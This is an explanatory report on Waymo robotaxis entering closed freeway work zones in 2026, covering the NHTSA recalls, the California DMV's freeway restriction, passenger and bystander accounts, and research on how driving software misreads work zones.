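When the California restriction became public on November 17, 2026, Waymo gave no cause for the latest incursions. It called them "largely isolated incidents", Potter reported. Two days later the company filed a new recall with NHTSA, number 26E086, and announced it on November 20, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

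Wilkins quotes the cause given for this recall as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. He attributes the words to the California DMV, but his link leads to the recall report at NHTSA, so they are almost certainly Waymo's.

Failed recognition is thus a stated cause in both the spring and the autumn. It is less clear whether priorities also played a part in the autumn. "Failing to avoid" could refer to a second fault, in how the ADS chose its path, or it could describe the result of failed recognition. The phrase does not mention other freeway hazards, which Waymo had blamed in June.

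The new recall covers eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. The three cars on November 9 drove into lanes coned off for construction. The eight earlier incidents may not all have involved work zones, because this recall concerns closed freeway lanes in general, and a lane can also be closed after a crash.

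Rivers puts the number of recalled cars at 4,488, including both fifth- and sixth-generation systems. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report that gives the number as 3,871, but that is the figure from the June recall and probably a mix-up.

Wilkins writes that the eight incidents involved both generations too. If so, cars outside the June recall can account for only some of them. Every fifth-generation car that could operate without a driver had the June software by the end of June, and cars built later receive the latest release. Any fifth-generation car that entered a closed lane in October or November was therefore running the June repair or a newer release.

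That conclusion depends on one sentence in a news article, and Wilkins may have been describing the recalled fleet rather than the cars in the incidents. Sixth-generation vans had become more common in the meantime. On August 14, the California Public Utilities Commission approved a passenger safety plan covering the Ojai (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). It is also uncertain whether the vans had the June repair. Waymo wrote that "all vehicles capable of driverless operation" had received it, which taken literally could include the vans, but it wrote this in a recall that covered only fifth-generation systems.

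The timing weakly suggests a regression. Waymo resumed freeway driving on June 25 and has reported no incursions between then and October 1. Eight incidents followed in just over five weeks. A software release in September could produce that pattern, but so could the growth of freeway service after the summer or a decision by Waymo to count only from October.

The software version matters most for November 9, when three cars entered closed lanes. On November 6, Waymo had released an update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", as Wilkins quotes the recall report. The three cars may not have had it yet, since the June update took about two weeks to reach the whole fleet and the school-bus update took twelve days. The update may also have done little for a car that met an unexpected closure, because the word "exposure" suggests that it mainly steered cars away from known ones.

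The date of the incursions near Burlingame is uncertain, so it is unclear which software the three cars that the DMV cited were running. Potter gives November 5, the day before the update. KQED, writing on Tuesday, November 17, placed the incursions in the previous week, which fits November 9 better and would make these the three cars in Waymo's recall. Both dates fall within the period the recall covers, so Waymo's stated cause should apply either way.

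Waymo has described the problem as one of "unusual circumstances", according to The Machine Record. In June the company started updating its cars within eight days of deciding on a recall. Rivers reported that on November 30, eleven days after filing the new recall, Waymo was still working on a repair and keeping its robotaxis off the freeways.

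## The California DMV's findings and its November order

On Thursday, November 5, 2026, three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, just south of San Francisco International Airport. Waymo had resumed passenger rides on Bay Area freeways about three months earlier. On July 30, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) expected the cars back "in the coming days". Six days after the incursions, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state.

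The November 5 date comes from Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), which attributes it to the DMV. KQED placed the incursions a week later, but it also placed a second incident a week later than the DMV's date of November 6, so it was probably imprecise about both. If November 5 is right, the three cars that Waymo later reported to NHTSA for November 9 were a separate episode, two days before the order. The two dates may have been mixed up, since each involved three cars.

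### What is public about Burlingame

| Detail | What is public |
|---|---|
| Time of day | Nothing |
| Direction and lanes | Nothing |
| Type of closure | "Active construction closure" |
| Workers | Probably present, but not how many or how near |
| Way in and way out | Nothing |
| Speed and passengers | Nothing |
| Who reported it | Nothing |
| Harm | No injuries or collisions, according to Waymo |

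A "closure" could mean one lane, a ramp or the whole roadway. The cars may have driven between cones, as in the Bay Area in May, or past a closed ramp, as in Phoenix in April.

ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reported, citing the DMV, that the cars had put workers and equipment at risk. The DMV's own wording is more general, describing the work zones that Waymo's cars kept entering as places "where construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present". People were therefore probably on the site, but it is unclear how close they were to the cars.

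All three cars entered the same closure, so the time between their entries matters. If they entered within a minute, Waymo's staff had almost no chance to stop the second and third. If they entered an hour apart, Waymo had time to send its other cars around that stretch of US 101 and failed to do so.

It is also unclear how the DMV found out about the incursions. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, which covers companies that serve the public, requires Waymo to report collisions, cars that get stuck on the road, system failures and miles driven. A car that enters and leaves a work zone without hitting anything does not clearly belong in any of these reports. The DMV may have heard from the road crew, the Highway Patrol, a passenger or Waymo itself. It may also have learned from a police notice of a traffic violation, which officers have been able to issue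 since July 1. The company has 24 hours to send the DMV any notice that an officer marks for priority review because the driving was dangerous.

The DMV can obtain most of the missing details because the rules let it demand an incident's time and coordinates, video, the contributing factors and the car's software version.

### Why the DMV called it an imminent hazard

The DMV based its finding more on repeated incursions than on the details of the Burlingame incident. Its spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, attributed the hazard to "recurring incursions by [Waymo's] vehicles into active construction zones". He compared the Burlingame incident with the incursions of May 18 and told KQED that it had happened after "prior restrictions and corrective actions". A Waymo car's attempt to get past a Highway Patrol traffic break on Interstate 280 on November 6 also contributed to the order.

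This is a reasonable way to judge a hazard that has not yet hurt anyone. The May incursions could have come from a fault that Waymo would find and fix. By November, the company had kept passengers off the freeways for two months, changed the software and told NHTSA that every car had the repair. After more incursions followed, the DMV could no longer assume the next repair would work.

The DMV publicly named only two dates with incursions, May 18 and November 5. Phoenix lies outside its authority, but the department probably knew about the April incursions there, because its rules require companies to send it their federal defect reports on the day they file them, and Waymo's June report covers both Phoenix and California. Waymo's November recall report lists incidents from October 1 onward, but the company filed it eight days after the order. If the DMV already knew about the October incidents,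 it had a stronger basis for the word "recurring" than the two dates suggest.

Most of the evidence suggests that Waymo imposed the "prior restrictions" Groveman mentioned on itself, though the phrase could be read to mean that the state had imposed them. In its recall report to NHTSA, Waymo attributed the May restriction to its own Field Safety Committee. The American Bazaar also quoted a company statement that called the restriction voluntary and said Waymo had notified state and federal regulators.

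The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing on June 8, three weeks after the May incursions, supports this reading. It counts only two DMV actions against makers of driverless cars since the state first allowed them, neither against Waymo. The DMV could still have agreed on terms with Waymo informally, or issued an order after the paper was written. But Waymo most likely decided for itself both to leave the freeways in May and to bring passengers back to them in late July. Since November 11, Waymo has needed the DMV's agreement to return its driverless cars to the freeways.

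### What the order forbids

The public knows about the order through the DMV's statements to the press. The order took effect on November 11, but the DMV did not announce it until November 17, in an email that Paoletto quoted. The department has not explained the delay.

The DMV restricted both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Potter mentioned only the deployment permit. Restricting that permit alone would have kept passengers off the freeways but let Waymo test a fix there with empty cars, which are just as dangerous to road workers.

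Testing with a human driver apparently remains legal. The DMV referred only to "driverless vehicles" and did not list the permit for testing with a driver among the permits it had changed. Waymo told Paoletto that it planned to keep testing on highways with a "trained autonomous specialist" in the car.

The taxi service continues on surface streets, but some trips will take longer. This probably matters most around Los Angeles, where the distances are long. Waymo's service area there now includes Santa Clarita, Long Beach, Anaheim and Irvine, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*. Santa Clarita and Irvine are more than 60 miles apart, and few people would want to travel that far on city streets.

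### The regulation behind it

The order almost certainly rests on the rules the DMV adopted on April 28, 2026. Section 228.22 lets the department immediately restrict a deployment permit, including by "road type", if it finds an "imminent hazard", the phrase Groveman used. The match in wording is strong evidence, although the DMV's press statements do not cite a section.

The odd wording of section 228.22 could matter if Waymo ever challenged the order. The section belongs to the rules on deployment, while a companion set, Article 3.7, governs testing permits. Yet the section's sentence on immediate restrictions refers to a hazard from "autonomous vehicle testing", which, read literally, doesn't cover a taxi service. Section 228.24 does, because it allows an immediate restriction when "the deployment of autonomous vehicles" poses an imminent hazard.

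The California DMV can also restrict a permit more slowly, and the two procedures differ in how long the cars stay on the road.

| | Restriction with notice | Immediate restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Typical ground | "Unreasonable risk" of an accident or injury | "Imminent hazard" |
| Notice | 30 days | None |
| Time to request a hearing | 10 days, for a hearing before the restriction starts | 5 days |
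| Hearing | Before the restriction starts | Within 21 days of the request |
| If the DMV has not yet decided | The restriction has to wait | The restriction stays in force |

Under the slower procedure, a notice sent on November 11 would have let Waymo keep using the freeways until December 11, and possibly longer if it had asked for a hearing. The finding of an imminent hazard avoided that delay, during which the cars could have encountered more road works.

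The rules do not require an injury before the DMV acts. Their section on urgent requests for information lists both fatal collisions and running a red light as examples of incidents that may call for a fast answer. Driving into a closed work zone is at least as serious as running a red light.

If Waymo received the order on the day it took effect, its five days to request a hearing ended on November 16, the day before the DMV's announcement. A request made that day would have required a hearing by December 7. Publicly, Waymo spoke of working with the DMV and did not mention challenging the order.

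### What the DMV could do before April

Under the previous rules, from 2018, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. The California State Assembly paper describes two cases that show how awkward this was.

In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a center divider and a traffic sign. A rounding error had made the software falsely detect an error in the car's position, and the automated driving system shut down less than 2.5 seconds before the crash. The DMV took away the company's permit and reinstated it by late 2022, on the condition that a safety driver be in the car.

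The second case involved Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. In August 2023, its cars blocked emergency crews, froze at intersections and collided with a fire truck. The DMV did not want to shut Cruise down completely but had no formal power to do anything less, so it persuaded the company to halve its fleet. On October 2, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the person 20 feet. The DMV took away Cruise's driverless permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging. Cruise never got the permit back, and its robotaxi service closed.

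The April rules let the DMV formally impose the kind of limits it agreed with Cruise in August 2023. It can now restrict the number of cars, the area, the types of road, the weather conditions or the hours, or require a person in the car. Under the 2018 rules, its only formal response to Burlingame would have been to suspend or revoke Waymo's permit. By September 2025, Waymo was providing over a million passenger trips a month in California under that permit. The DMV might well have hesitated to take that step over three cars that hit nothing, and tried to negotiate instead. A voluntary agreement would have been hard to distinguish from the pause Waymo had already imposed on itself in May.

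### Whether a narrower order would have been enough

The best argument that the DMV went too far is that nobody was hurt. Waymo reported no collisions at Burlingame, and none are known from its cars' earlier incursions in California. The order also applies statewide, including in Los Angeles, although the incidents on both dates the DMV named were on Bay Area freeways.

The rules allowed several milder measures, but each has a weakness. A ban limited to the Bay Area would have made sense only if the fault were local, but Waymo's cars in Los Angeles run the same kind of software, and rows of cones look much the same there. A smaller fleet would have meant fewer incursions, but each remaining car would have been just as likely to enter a work zone. A nighttime ban might have helped, since many of the larger closures happen at night, but the public cannot judge that option without knowing what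 time the cars entered the Burlingame closure.

The DMV could also have ordered Waymo to avoid every closure announced by the state's transport department. That would have allowed most freeway trips, but it would not have protected crews who close a lane at short notice. According to the California DMV, the April rules let local emergency officials declare an area off limits, after which a company has two minutes to direct its cars out. The DMV mentions no similar power for road crews in its summary.

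Waymo's conduct also weakens the case against the order. The company stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets, though no regulator there is known to have required it, and on November 19 it reported a new safety defect to NHTSA. Waymo would struggle to argue that its cars were safe enough for freeways in California while keeping them off freeways in Arizona.

On the public evidence, the order looks proportionate. The DMV's inaction during the summer is harder to defend. It adopted the new rules three weeks before the May incursions, although some provisions took effect later. If the power to restrict permits was already in force, the DMV could have required Waymo to prove that its repair worked before the cars returned. As far as is known, it let Waymo decide whether the repair was adequate.

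### Waymo's response

Waymo did not deny that its cars had entered the closure. In a statement to several news outlets, it called the incursions "recent freeway construction zone encounters on U.S. 101" and said they had caused no injuries or collisions. ABC News took this to cover both incidents the DMV cited, but that sentence mentions only US 101, not the traffic break on Interstate 280. "Encounters" could refer only to the three cars on November 5 or also to those on November 9.

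Waymo did not say when its temporary freeway pause in Phoenix, Miami and Austin began. If it began with the announcement on November 17, driverless cars may have stayed on freeways in those cities for up to six days after California found them to be an imminent hazard.

Waymo stressed that its service was still running on surface streets, with more than half a million trips a week across all its cities. That figure roughly indicates how much of the business the order did not affect, but it does not measure the risk on freeways. Waymo did not say how many of its trips had used a freeway.

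### What Waymo has to prove

The restriction stays until Waymo demonstrates that it has corrected the faults. According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, the company must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain. This requires more than fixing how the cars handle closed lanes. Emergency vehicles are presumably included because of the traffic break, and "other situations" could include almost anything on a freeway, because Waymo's domain covers freeways at all hours and speeds.

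Getting a restriction lifted is simpler than adding freeways to a permit. To add a new type of road, a company must apply for an amendment, pay $3,275 and drive at least 25,000 test miles. To have a restriction lifted, it submits data showing how it has addressed the faults, and the DMV must lift the restriction once the agency is satisfied. The section sets no deadline for a decision and no standard for how good the data must be.

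A simple calculation shows how much the choice of standard matters. Suppose that a car has a probability $r$ of entering a closure each time it encounters one. The probability that it passes $n$ closures without a single incursion is

$$(1 - r)^n$$

To be 95% confident that the true rate is below $r$, Waymo would need about $3/r$ clean passes. That means about 3,000 clean passes to show a rate below 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 to show one below 1 in 10,000.

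The formula assumes that each pass is an independent test, but the Burlingame incursions are a good reason to doubt that. Three cars entered the same closure, probably because the same thing misled them all. Similarly, a thousand correct passes of one well-marked closure would be much weaker evidence than a thousand correct passes of different closures. The DMV would have to consider how varied the closures were as well as the number of passes.

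Waymo can't collect this evidence with driverless cars on California freeways. It can still use simulations, closed courses and recordings from earlier drives, or drive past real closures with a specialist at the wheel. Driving past real closures is the most realistic option, but the specialist will rightly take over whenever the car seems about to enter a work zone. Engineers then have to estimate from the car's records whether it would have corrected itself.

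By early December, Waymo had not announced a return to the freeways. *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S* (Anderson, 2026) reported the national pause on November 20, and Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on a repair on November 30. The recall query that NHTSA opened on November 6 is about school buses, not work zones.

The November recall gives the DMV another possible ground for keeping the cars off freeways. The April rules let it immediately restrict or suspend a permit for cars whose automated driving system is under an open federal recall, even without finding an imminent hazard. The DMV could not have relied on this recall for its November 11 order, because Waymo filed it eight days later. But while the recall remains open, the DMV could use it to restrict the recalled cars even if Waymo successfully challenged the original finding.

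## What passengers and bystanders recorded

Neither Waymo nor the California DMV has publicly described any of the incursions from start to finish. The most detailed account comes from Elliot Slade of San Francisco, who was riding home with his fiancée in May when their Waymo drove through a line of cones on US 101. He filmed part of the ride and wrote about it on X that night.

Local television also covered this ride. KION's *Bay Area couple says Waymo sped through construction zone, followed by police* (2026) carried a video from the San Francisco station KPIX, and The Washington Times (2026) quotes Slade's interview with that station, so the many retellings all come from one witness.

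### Elliot Slade's ride on US 101

Tangermann reported in *Waymo Pulled Its Cars From the Freeway After One Fled Police* that the couple were heading home to the Mission District. They reached the work zone about five minutes into the drive along US 101, according to Johns. Slade recalled signs, lights and cones, with lanes merging and cars "all over the place". A voice in the car told them to keep their seatbelts on. The car tried to merge but couldn't. It then "darted right through traffic cones and police" and accelerated, Slade wrote in a post that Guessing Headlights reprinted.

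Slade told KPIX that the Waymo went down the closed lane at 70 miles per hour toward what the couple thought were trucks. A Highway Patrol car chased them, and Slade heard shouts of "Stop Waymo". The couple apparently tried to reach the company, but "no one was picking up". The high-speed driving lasted about 20 seconds, according to Moneywise's *‘We’re going to die right here in the Waymo’*. The Waymo then left the work zone, took an exit and stopped in a residential neighborhood.

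At 70 miles per hour, a car covers about 2,050 feet in 20 seconds. Slade's car had to accelerate first, but even at an average of 50 it would have gone nearly 1,500 feet. That is more than twice the 645 feet a driver needs to stop at 65, so the car may well have passed any empty stretch behind the cones and reached the area where people work. It is uncertain how close the car came to anything there. Slade wrote in his first posts that it swerved around huge trucks, which is more than he told KPIX.

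Both numbers are a frightened passenger's estimates. That night he wrote only of "highway speeds". A speed of 70 miles per hour would exceed California's usual freeway limit of 65, which Waymo's cars are supposed to observe. His footage might make it possible to check the speed. For example, if the car passes two signs 300 feet apart in three seconds, it is going 100 feet per second, or 68 miles per hour. No outlet that covered the ride reported such a measurement.

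It also matters who spoke to the couple before the car crossed the cones, because if remote assistance was involved, a person may have suggested or approved the path through them. SFist (2026) took Slade's second video to show that a remote operator had taken over the car. Slade was less sure, writing of "a remote operator or something". A seatbelt reminder could just as well be a recording, or come from staff who talk to riders and have no part in the driving. In its federal recall report, Waymo blames only the ADS.

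Tangermann's headline describes the car as fleeing the police. It must have felt that way from inside, but the ADS may have failed to detect the patrol car, or detected it and found no safe place to stop. Stopping on a nearby road was consistent with Waymo's plan for a car in trouble on the freeway, but speeding up was not. It is unclear whether the officers followed the car off the freeway.

### How Waymo treated the couple

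After the car stopped, a Waymo representative came on the line. Slade recalled in a CBS interview, which Tangermann relays, that the representative told them "from what I could see, it seemed like a stressful experience" and asked what they wanted to do next. So the representative had some view of the ride, live or afterward, although nobody had answered during the fast stretch.

She also asked whether they wanted to continue the trip, apparently in the same car. Either she did not know that it had just driven through a work zone, or Waymo had no rule that would take such a car out of service at once. The couple got out and took an Uber home.

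Waymo later offered them three free rides worth up to $40 each, according to The Washington Times. This matches Moneywise's total of $120, and Tangermann's figure of $40 is probably the value of a single ride. By late June, Slade had taken one more Waymo ride and told Johns that he did not want to use the service again. He has not mentioned getting an explanation from Waymo.

Waymo did not discuss the ride publicly. When it paused freeway service on May 21, it said its cars safely pass construction zones "more than 10,000 times each day", SFist reported.

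### Whether this was one of the seven cars of May 18

Slade's car was very likely one of the seven that Waymo reported to NHTSA for Monday, May 18. The Washington Times states this as fact but cites no confirmation from Waymo.

The posts are dated Tuesday, May 19, and describe a ride "tonight". The couple could have ridden on Monday evening and posted after midnight, or the posts could show the date in a time zone further east. If they rode on Tuesday evening, the car was on a freeway the same day Waymo's safety committee restricted freeway driving, and Waymo left a police chase out of its report to NHTSA. This is possible, but Monday is the simpler explanation.

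How Slade's car entered the closure also matches Waymo's account. Waymo reported that the seven cars drove between the cones of a neighboring closed lane, and Slade's car went through cones after failing to merge. Slade wrote that "the road was closed", which suggests more than one lane, but crews close a whole roadway one lane at a time, so a car could enter a full closure the same way.

### The traffic break on Interstate 280

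On Friday, November 6, the Highway Patrol ran a traffic break on northbound Interstate 280 near John Daly Boulevard, at the southern edge of San Francisco, to clear debris. Someone in the front row of traffic behind the patrol cars filmed a Waymo car trying to get past them. The clip had more than 3.3 million views by November 17, according to Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*.

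Three writers who described the footage agree that the Waymo car approached the patrol cars and tried to pass. Potter and Barmann add that an officer swerved to block it. The three accounts differ on how aggressive the car looked. Maxwell (2026) writes in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* that it sped past traffic, came dangerously close to a patrol car and at one point turned on its signal. Barmann (2026) writes in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* that it tried to blast past both patrol cars in the fast lane and then to steer around the officer who swerved. Potter describes the car edging toward an opening and hesitating before a cruiser closed the gap. The car ended up back in line with the other traffic.

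The Highway Patrol told NBC Bay Area that several officers had used their cars to keep the Waymo car from passing, Potter reported. The agency had not been in contact with Waymo about the incident, before or after. Potter found no report of a citation.

The traffic break almost certainly happened on November 6. In his article on the freeway restriction, Potter recounts the incidents the DMV had cited and places the traffic break one day after the Burlingame incursions of November 5. Maxwell put it on Tuesday, November 10, and Barmann put it early that week, but November 10 is when the television station ABC7 shared the video, and the Highway Patrol had not yet commented when Maxwell wrote.

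The traffic break was not an incursion, although the DMV counted it among its reasons for the freeway restriction. Nobody had set up a work zone on Interstate 280, and the car never got past the police. KQED also reported it as a separate incident from the work-zone entries at Burlingame.

In both situations, the pavement ahead is clear and the stored map shows an open lane, but a temporary signal has closed it. Cones stand still and look much the same everywhere, whereas in a traffic break the signal is the movement of the police cars. Software that treats each patrol car as another vehicle changing lanes will keep finding gaps beside it, and may take one as it would when overtaking a slow truck. A human driver sees the same gaps but understands that the officers are weaving on purpose. Barmann wondered whether a Waymo car recognizes police only when their lights are flashing. Waymo has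 not publicly answered that question.

The danger is similar as well, since the people clearing debris ahead depend on the traffic staying back, just as a road crew does.

### How police stop a car without a driver

Officers had few options in either case. On US 101 they shouted at the car, and on Interstate 280 they put their own cars in its way. An earlier case on Interstate 280, also outside a work zone, went more smoothly because traffic had already stopped. A grass fire closed the freeway in Woodside on August 30, and officers escorted stranded drivers the wrong way back to an exit. The Mountain View Voice reported that a Highway Patrol officer had to take over from the automated driving system of a Waymo car caught there.

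Since July 1, California has required companies to give police and firefighters an emergency line that reaches a remote operator within 30 seconds, according to Maxwell. This would help with a car stuck at a closure, but much less with one moving at freeway speed. A car going 65 miles per hour travels more than half a mile in 30 seconds, and Slade's whole ride through the work zone took about 20 seconds.

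### Phoenix and Burlingame

News outlets have published no footage of the six Phoenix incursions in April and cited no police logs, so Waymo's account is the only one available. Popa (2026) writes in *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* that the cars in the recall drove past signs, cones and flashing lights. Waymo's report mentions signs in Phoenix and cones in the Bay Area, but no lights. Flashing lights appear in Slade's account, so Popa may have applied one rider's description to the other incidents.

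Barmann probably combined two events when he appeared to describe a video from Burlingame. He writes that the DMV cited the construction-zone video from May, which "apparently involved three different Waymo vehicles" in Burlingame. The three cars entered the Burlingame closure in November, but the May video shows the inside of Slade's car. Both events happened on US 101, so they are easy to confuse. No passenger from Burlingame has spoken publicly.

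Police records could fill some of these gaps. A dispatch log of the May chase, for instance, would probably include the time and the stretch of US 101, and so show whether Slade's ride took place on Monday.

### What the recordings add to the official accounts

Slade's account gives most of the details about one car that Waymo left out of its report to NHTSA: a rough speed, what the police did, whether staff answered and how the car got out. His video was public on May 19, about a month before Waymo's count of thirteen incursions came out. Koopman later called the ride the "tip of the iceberg" in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, after the count was public.

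Because nobody crashed, a ride like this may leave no public record without a witness. Philip Koopman, who researches automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, made a similar point to Moneywise about Waymo cars that drove into floods or passed stopped school buses. He argued that the safety data are incomplete if such cases do not count because they caused no serious crash.

Waymo's June software update gives some indirect support to Slade's account. He had complained in May that the car sped up, that police had to chase it and that nobody answered. The update changed the cars' speed inside work zones, their response to emergency vehicles, and remote assistance. These changes closely match his complaints, though Waymo may have made them in response to other rides.

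Video shot from the back seat cannot show what the software perceived. Slade's car entered the closed lane after it failed to merge, which fits the fault in priorities that Waymo described. Koopman likewise suggested that cars might enter a closed road to get around backed-up traffic. But the car then accelerated as if the lane were open, which fits a failure to recognize the work zone. Both faults may have contributed. The video from Interstate 280 also cannot show whether the ADS had identified the patrol cars as police.

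Published accounts are also a poor sample of these rides, since a passenger who fears for his life is much more likely to post a video than one whose car drifts behind some cones and drives out again. Of the seven cars on May 18, at most one has a public account from inside. The others may have been empty, or their riders may not have noticed anything wrong. Waymo wrote that its cars may drive "at speed" in work zones, so Slade's was probably not the only fast one, but the others may not have reached 70 miles per hour as his did.

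## Research on why automated vehicles misread work zones

Researchers have tested other driving software on scenes like the closed work zones that Waymo cars entered, but no published outside study has used the sensor records from those cars. The results can make an explanation of the incursions more or less plausible, but they cannot establish it. In June, Waymo named two failures, not recognizing the work zone and giving too much weight to other hazards. There is much more research on the first than on the second.

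Cars from other companies have made similar mistakes. *Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning* (Liao, Sun et al., 2025) lists a Cruise robotaxi that entered an active construction site in 2023 and a Xiaomi car with driver assistance that failed to slow down for highway works in China in 2025. Three people died in the Xiaomi crash.

### Detecting cones, signs and arrow boards

Several recent studies use ROADWork, a collection of 7,416 images from 18 US cities. Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compiled it (*ROADWork Dataset*, 2024) and labeled 15 kinds of object, including cones, barriers, arrow boards and police officers. Earlier driving datasets had few work zones; nuScenes, one of the best known, has only 19 drives through one.

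The team first tried two general-purpose detectors, which are meant to find any object a user names. They scored 2.9 and 4.2 on average precision, a scale from 0 to 100 that rewards finding objects and penalizes false alarms. A standard detector trained on ROADWork images scored about 30, so a lack of work-zone examples caused much of the general-purpose detectors' weakness.

Work-zone equipment also differs from place to place. A detector trained on one city scored lower in other cities than a detector trained on all of them, by about 5 points for cones, 12 for arrow boards and 21 for vertical panels, even after researchers tried to adapt it. But these differences are a weak explanation for the Waymo incursions, because the company had driven in both Phoenix and the Bay Area for years.

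Signs are harder for the software than cones because it has to read them. Ghosh and colleagues counted 360 different wordings and 62 kinds of picture on temporary signs. Some signs apply only to pedestrians or delivery trucks, and others make sense only together with a second sign. An existing text-recognition program got 56% of the words right overall but only 13% on signs smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. Enlarging the small signs before reading them raised that to about 35%.

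A sign looks small mostly because it is far away, and a car at freeway speed has to read it from far away to have time to react. The Phoenix cars may plausibly have noticed the ramp closure signs too late or not at all. But the percentages are weak evidence about Waymo's cars, which combine several cameras with radar and lidar. Most of the ROADWork images come from smartphones, nearly all of them taken by day in good weather.

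### From a row of cones to a closed lane

Software that has detected every cone still has to work out where the closed area begins and which side of the cones is open. *Framework and Multi-modal Dataset for Roadwork Zone Detection and Geo-localization* (2026) notes that the edge of a work zone is often unclear because the cones are sparse and irregular.

Sahu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *WZPlanner*, measured this step separately. They trained a network on about 138,000 simulated images to draw ordinary lane lines and work zone boundaries. A boundary counted as found if the drawn curve was on average within half a meter of the true one. The scores below are for the camera-only version. They run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of boundaries found with the share of drawn boundaries that were real.

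| Test | Lane lines | Work-zone boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated towns used in training | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Simulated towns new to the network | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Real roads, at a site left out of training | 0.90 | 0.51 |

Before the real-road test, the team trained the network further on three other real sites. Adding lidar raised the work-zone score on real roads from 0.51 to 0.55 but made little difference in simulation.

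When an earlier version of the network misclassified a boundary, it most often labeled the edge of a work zone as an ordinary lane line, which a car may cross to change lanes. A car that made this error in the Bay Area on May 18 would have driven between the cones as if changing lanes normally, which fits what Waymo reported. Waymo has not disclosed whether its software made this error.

Crews could make this step easier. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAGE* that the federal manual on traffic control now has a part on automated vehicles, which recommends consistent sign placement, wider reflective material on cones or shorter gaps between them, and continuous markings where lanes shift. The manual allows gaps of up to 130 feet between cones along a closed lane at 65 miles per hour, which leaves software with a lot to infer.

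### When the map or the paint shows an open lane

A detailed road map usually helps an automated car, but it can mislead the car when crews have closed a lane. Waymo tells riders that its maps contain fixed road features and that it considers construction zones when choosing routes.

Experiments show that software can rely too much on a map. *NavMapFusion* (2025) describes a model that combines a simple navigation map with sensor data to draw the road around a car. The model sometimes left out parts of the road that the sensors could detect but the map lacked. When the researchers deleted more than 70% of the map's lines, it did worse than with no map. Deleting 10% of the lines at random during training made it more robust.

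In a work zone, the conflict is reversed because the map contains a lane that the car must not use. Peng (2025) warns more generally in *Uni-PrevPredMap* that methods built on a stored map may perform much worse when the map is inaccurate or incomplete. Both papers are about mapping the road rather than deciding where to drive, so they only indirectly support the idea that Waymo's cars trusted the map over the cones.

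Sahu and colleagues describe an older system that handled conflicts between the map, the painted lanes and the edge of the work zone by choosing which to follow in each situation. Its weakness was that it first had to identify the situation correctly. Their own planner similarly depends on detecting the work zone. It normally pulls the car toward the middle of the lane, but stops doing so within 25 meters of a work zone it has detected. At 65 miles per hour, a car covers 25 meters in less than a second.

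Painted lines also cause problems. According to *WorkDrive* (2026), models learn to depend on cues such as lane markings and permanent signs, which road works change or remove. In one-night closures, however, crews usually leave the paint unchanged, so the old lines continue through the closed area.

This probably doesn't fully explain the Bay Area incursions. Those cars started in an open lane, where the paint, the map and the cones should all have indicated that they could continue. The paint may have shown that a lane change was allowed, but something else must have caused the cars to leave the open lane. An outdated map is a simpler explanation for why cars entered closed ramps in Phoenix, since a map that showed a ramp as open could have led a car to take it.

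### Choosing the wrong path

Liu and colleagues cite Waymo's June recall as an example of the problem, but they tested their own software on ROADWork scenes. The software had to predict the rest of a human driver's path from a single image and the first stretch of that path. It generated 120 possible paths and ranked them by geometry, including their position relative to cones and barriers.

In 87% of 2,306 test scenes, at least one of the 120 paths was on average within 10 pixels of the human's path, but the software often picked a different one. The best available path was off by an average of 6 pixels and the chosen path by nearly 13, so choosing a worse path caused 53% of the error.

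The team then added a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, and trained it to state which side of the road the work zone was on before proposing a path. When it named a side, its answer matched a human description 93% of the time. But 2.25% of its proposed paths still ended on the work zone's side, in scenes where the human driver's path did not. Correct recognition therefore did not guarantee a correct path, which makes it more plausible that a Waymo car could detect a closure and still enter it.

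The best results came from using the model's path only to help rank the 120 candidates, followed by a check against rules from the federal manual. In the table, a violation is a path that breaks one of the test's hard limits, for example by entering the work area or hitting a cone.

| Method | Average error (pixels) | Paths with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the car's recent motion | 21.5 | 6.6% |
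| General-purpose vision-language model | 25.8 | 6.7% |
| Geometric ranking alone | 12.9 | 2.7% |
| Specially trained vision-language model alone | 12.2 | 3.3% |
| Ranking, trained model and rule check together | 11.8 | 1.7% |

The general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had a larger average error than a method that ignored the work zone and just extended the car's recent motion. Liao and colleagues got even worse results when they tested six vision-language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, on ROADWork. The models failed in 70% to 82% of the scenarios. Common failures included confusion around large work vehicles, mistakes where lanes shifted, and overreaction to signs.

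Those failure rates depend heavily on the test. A scenario counted as failed if, for more than half of its images, the model's path was over 50 pixels off on average and over 100 pixels off at the end. In the test by Liu and colleagues, the average errors of the much smaller Qwen model would have been within both limits, although the two teams used different instructions and perhaps different image sizes. The six models are also outdated.

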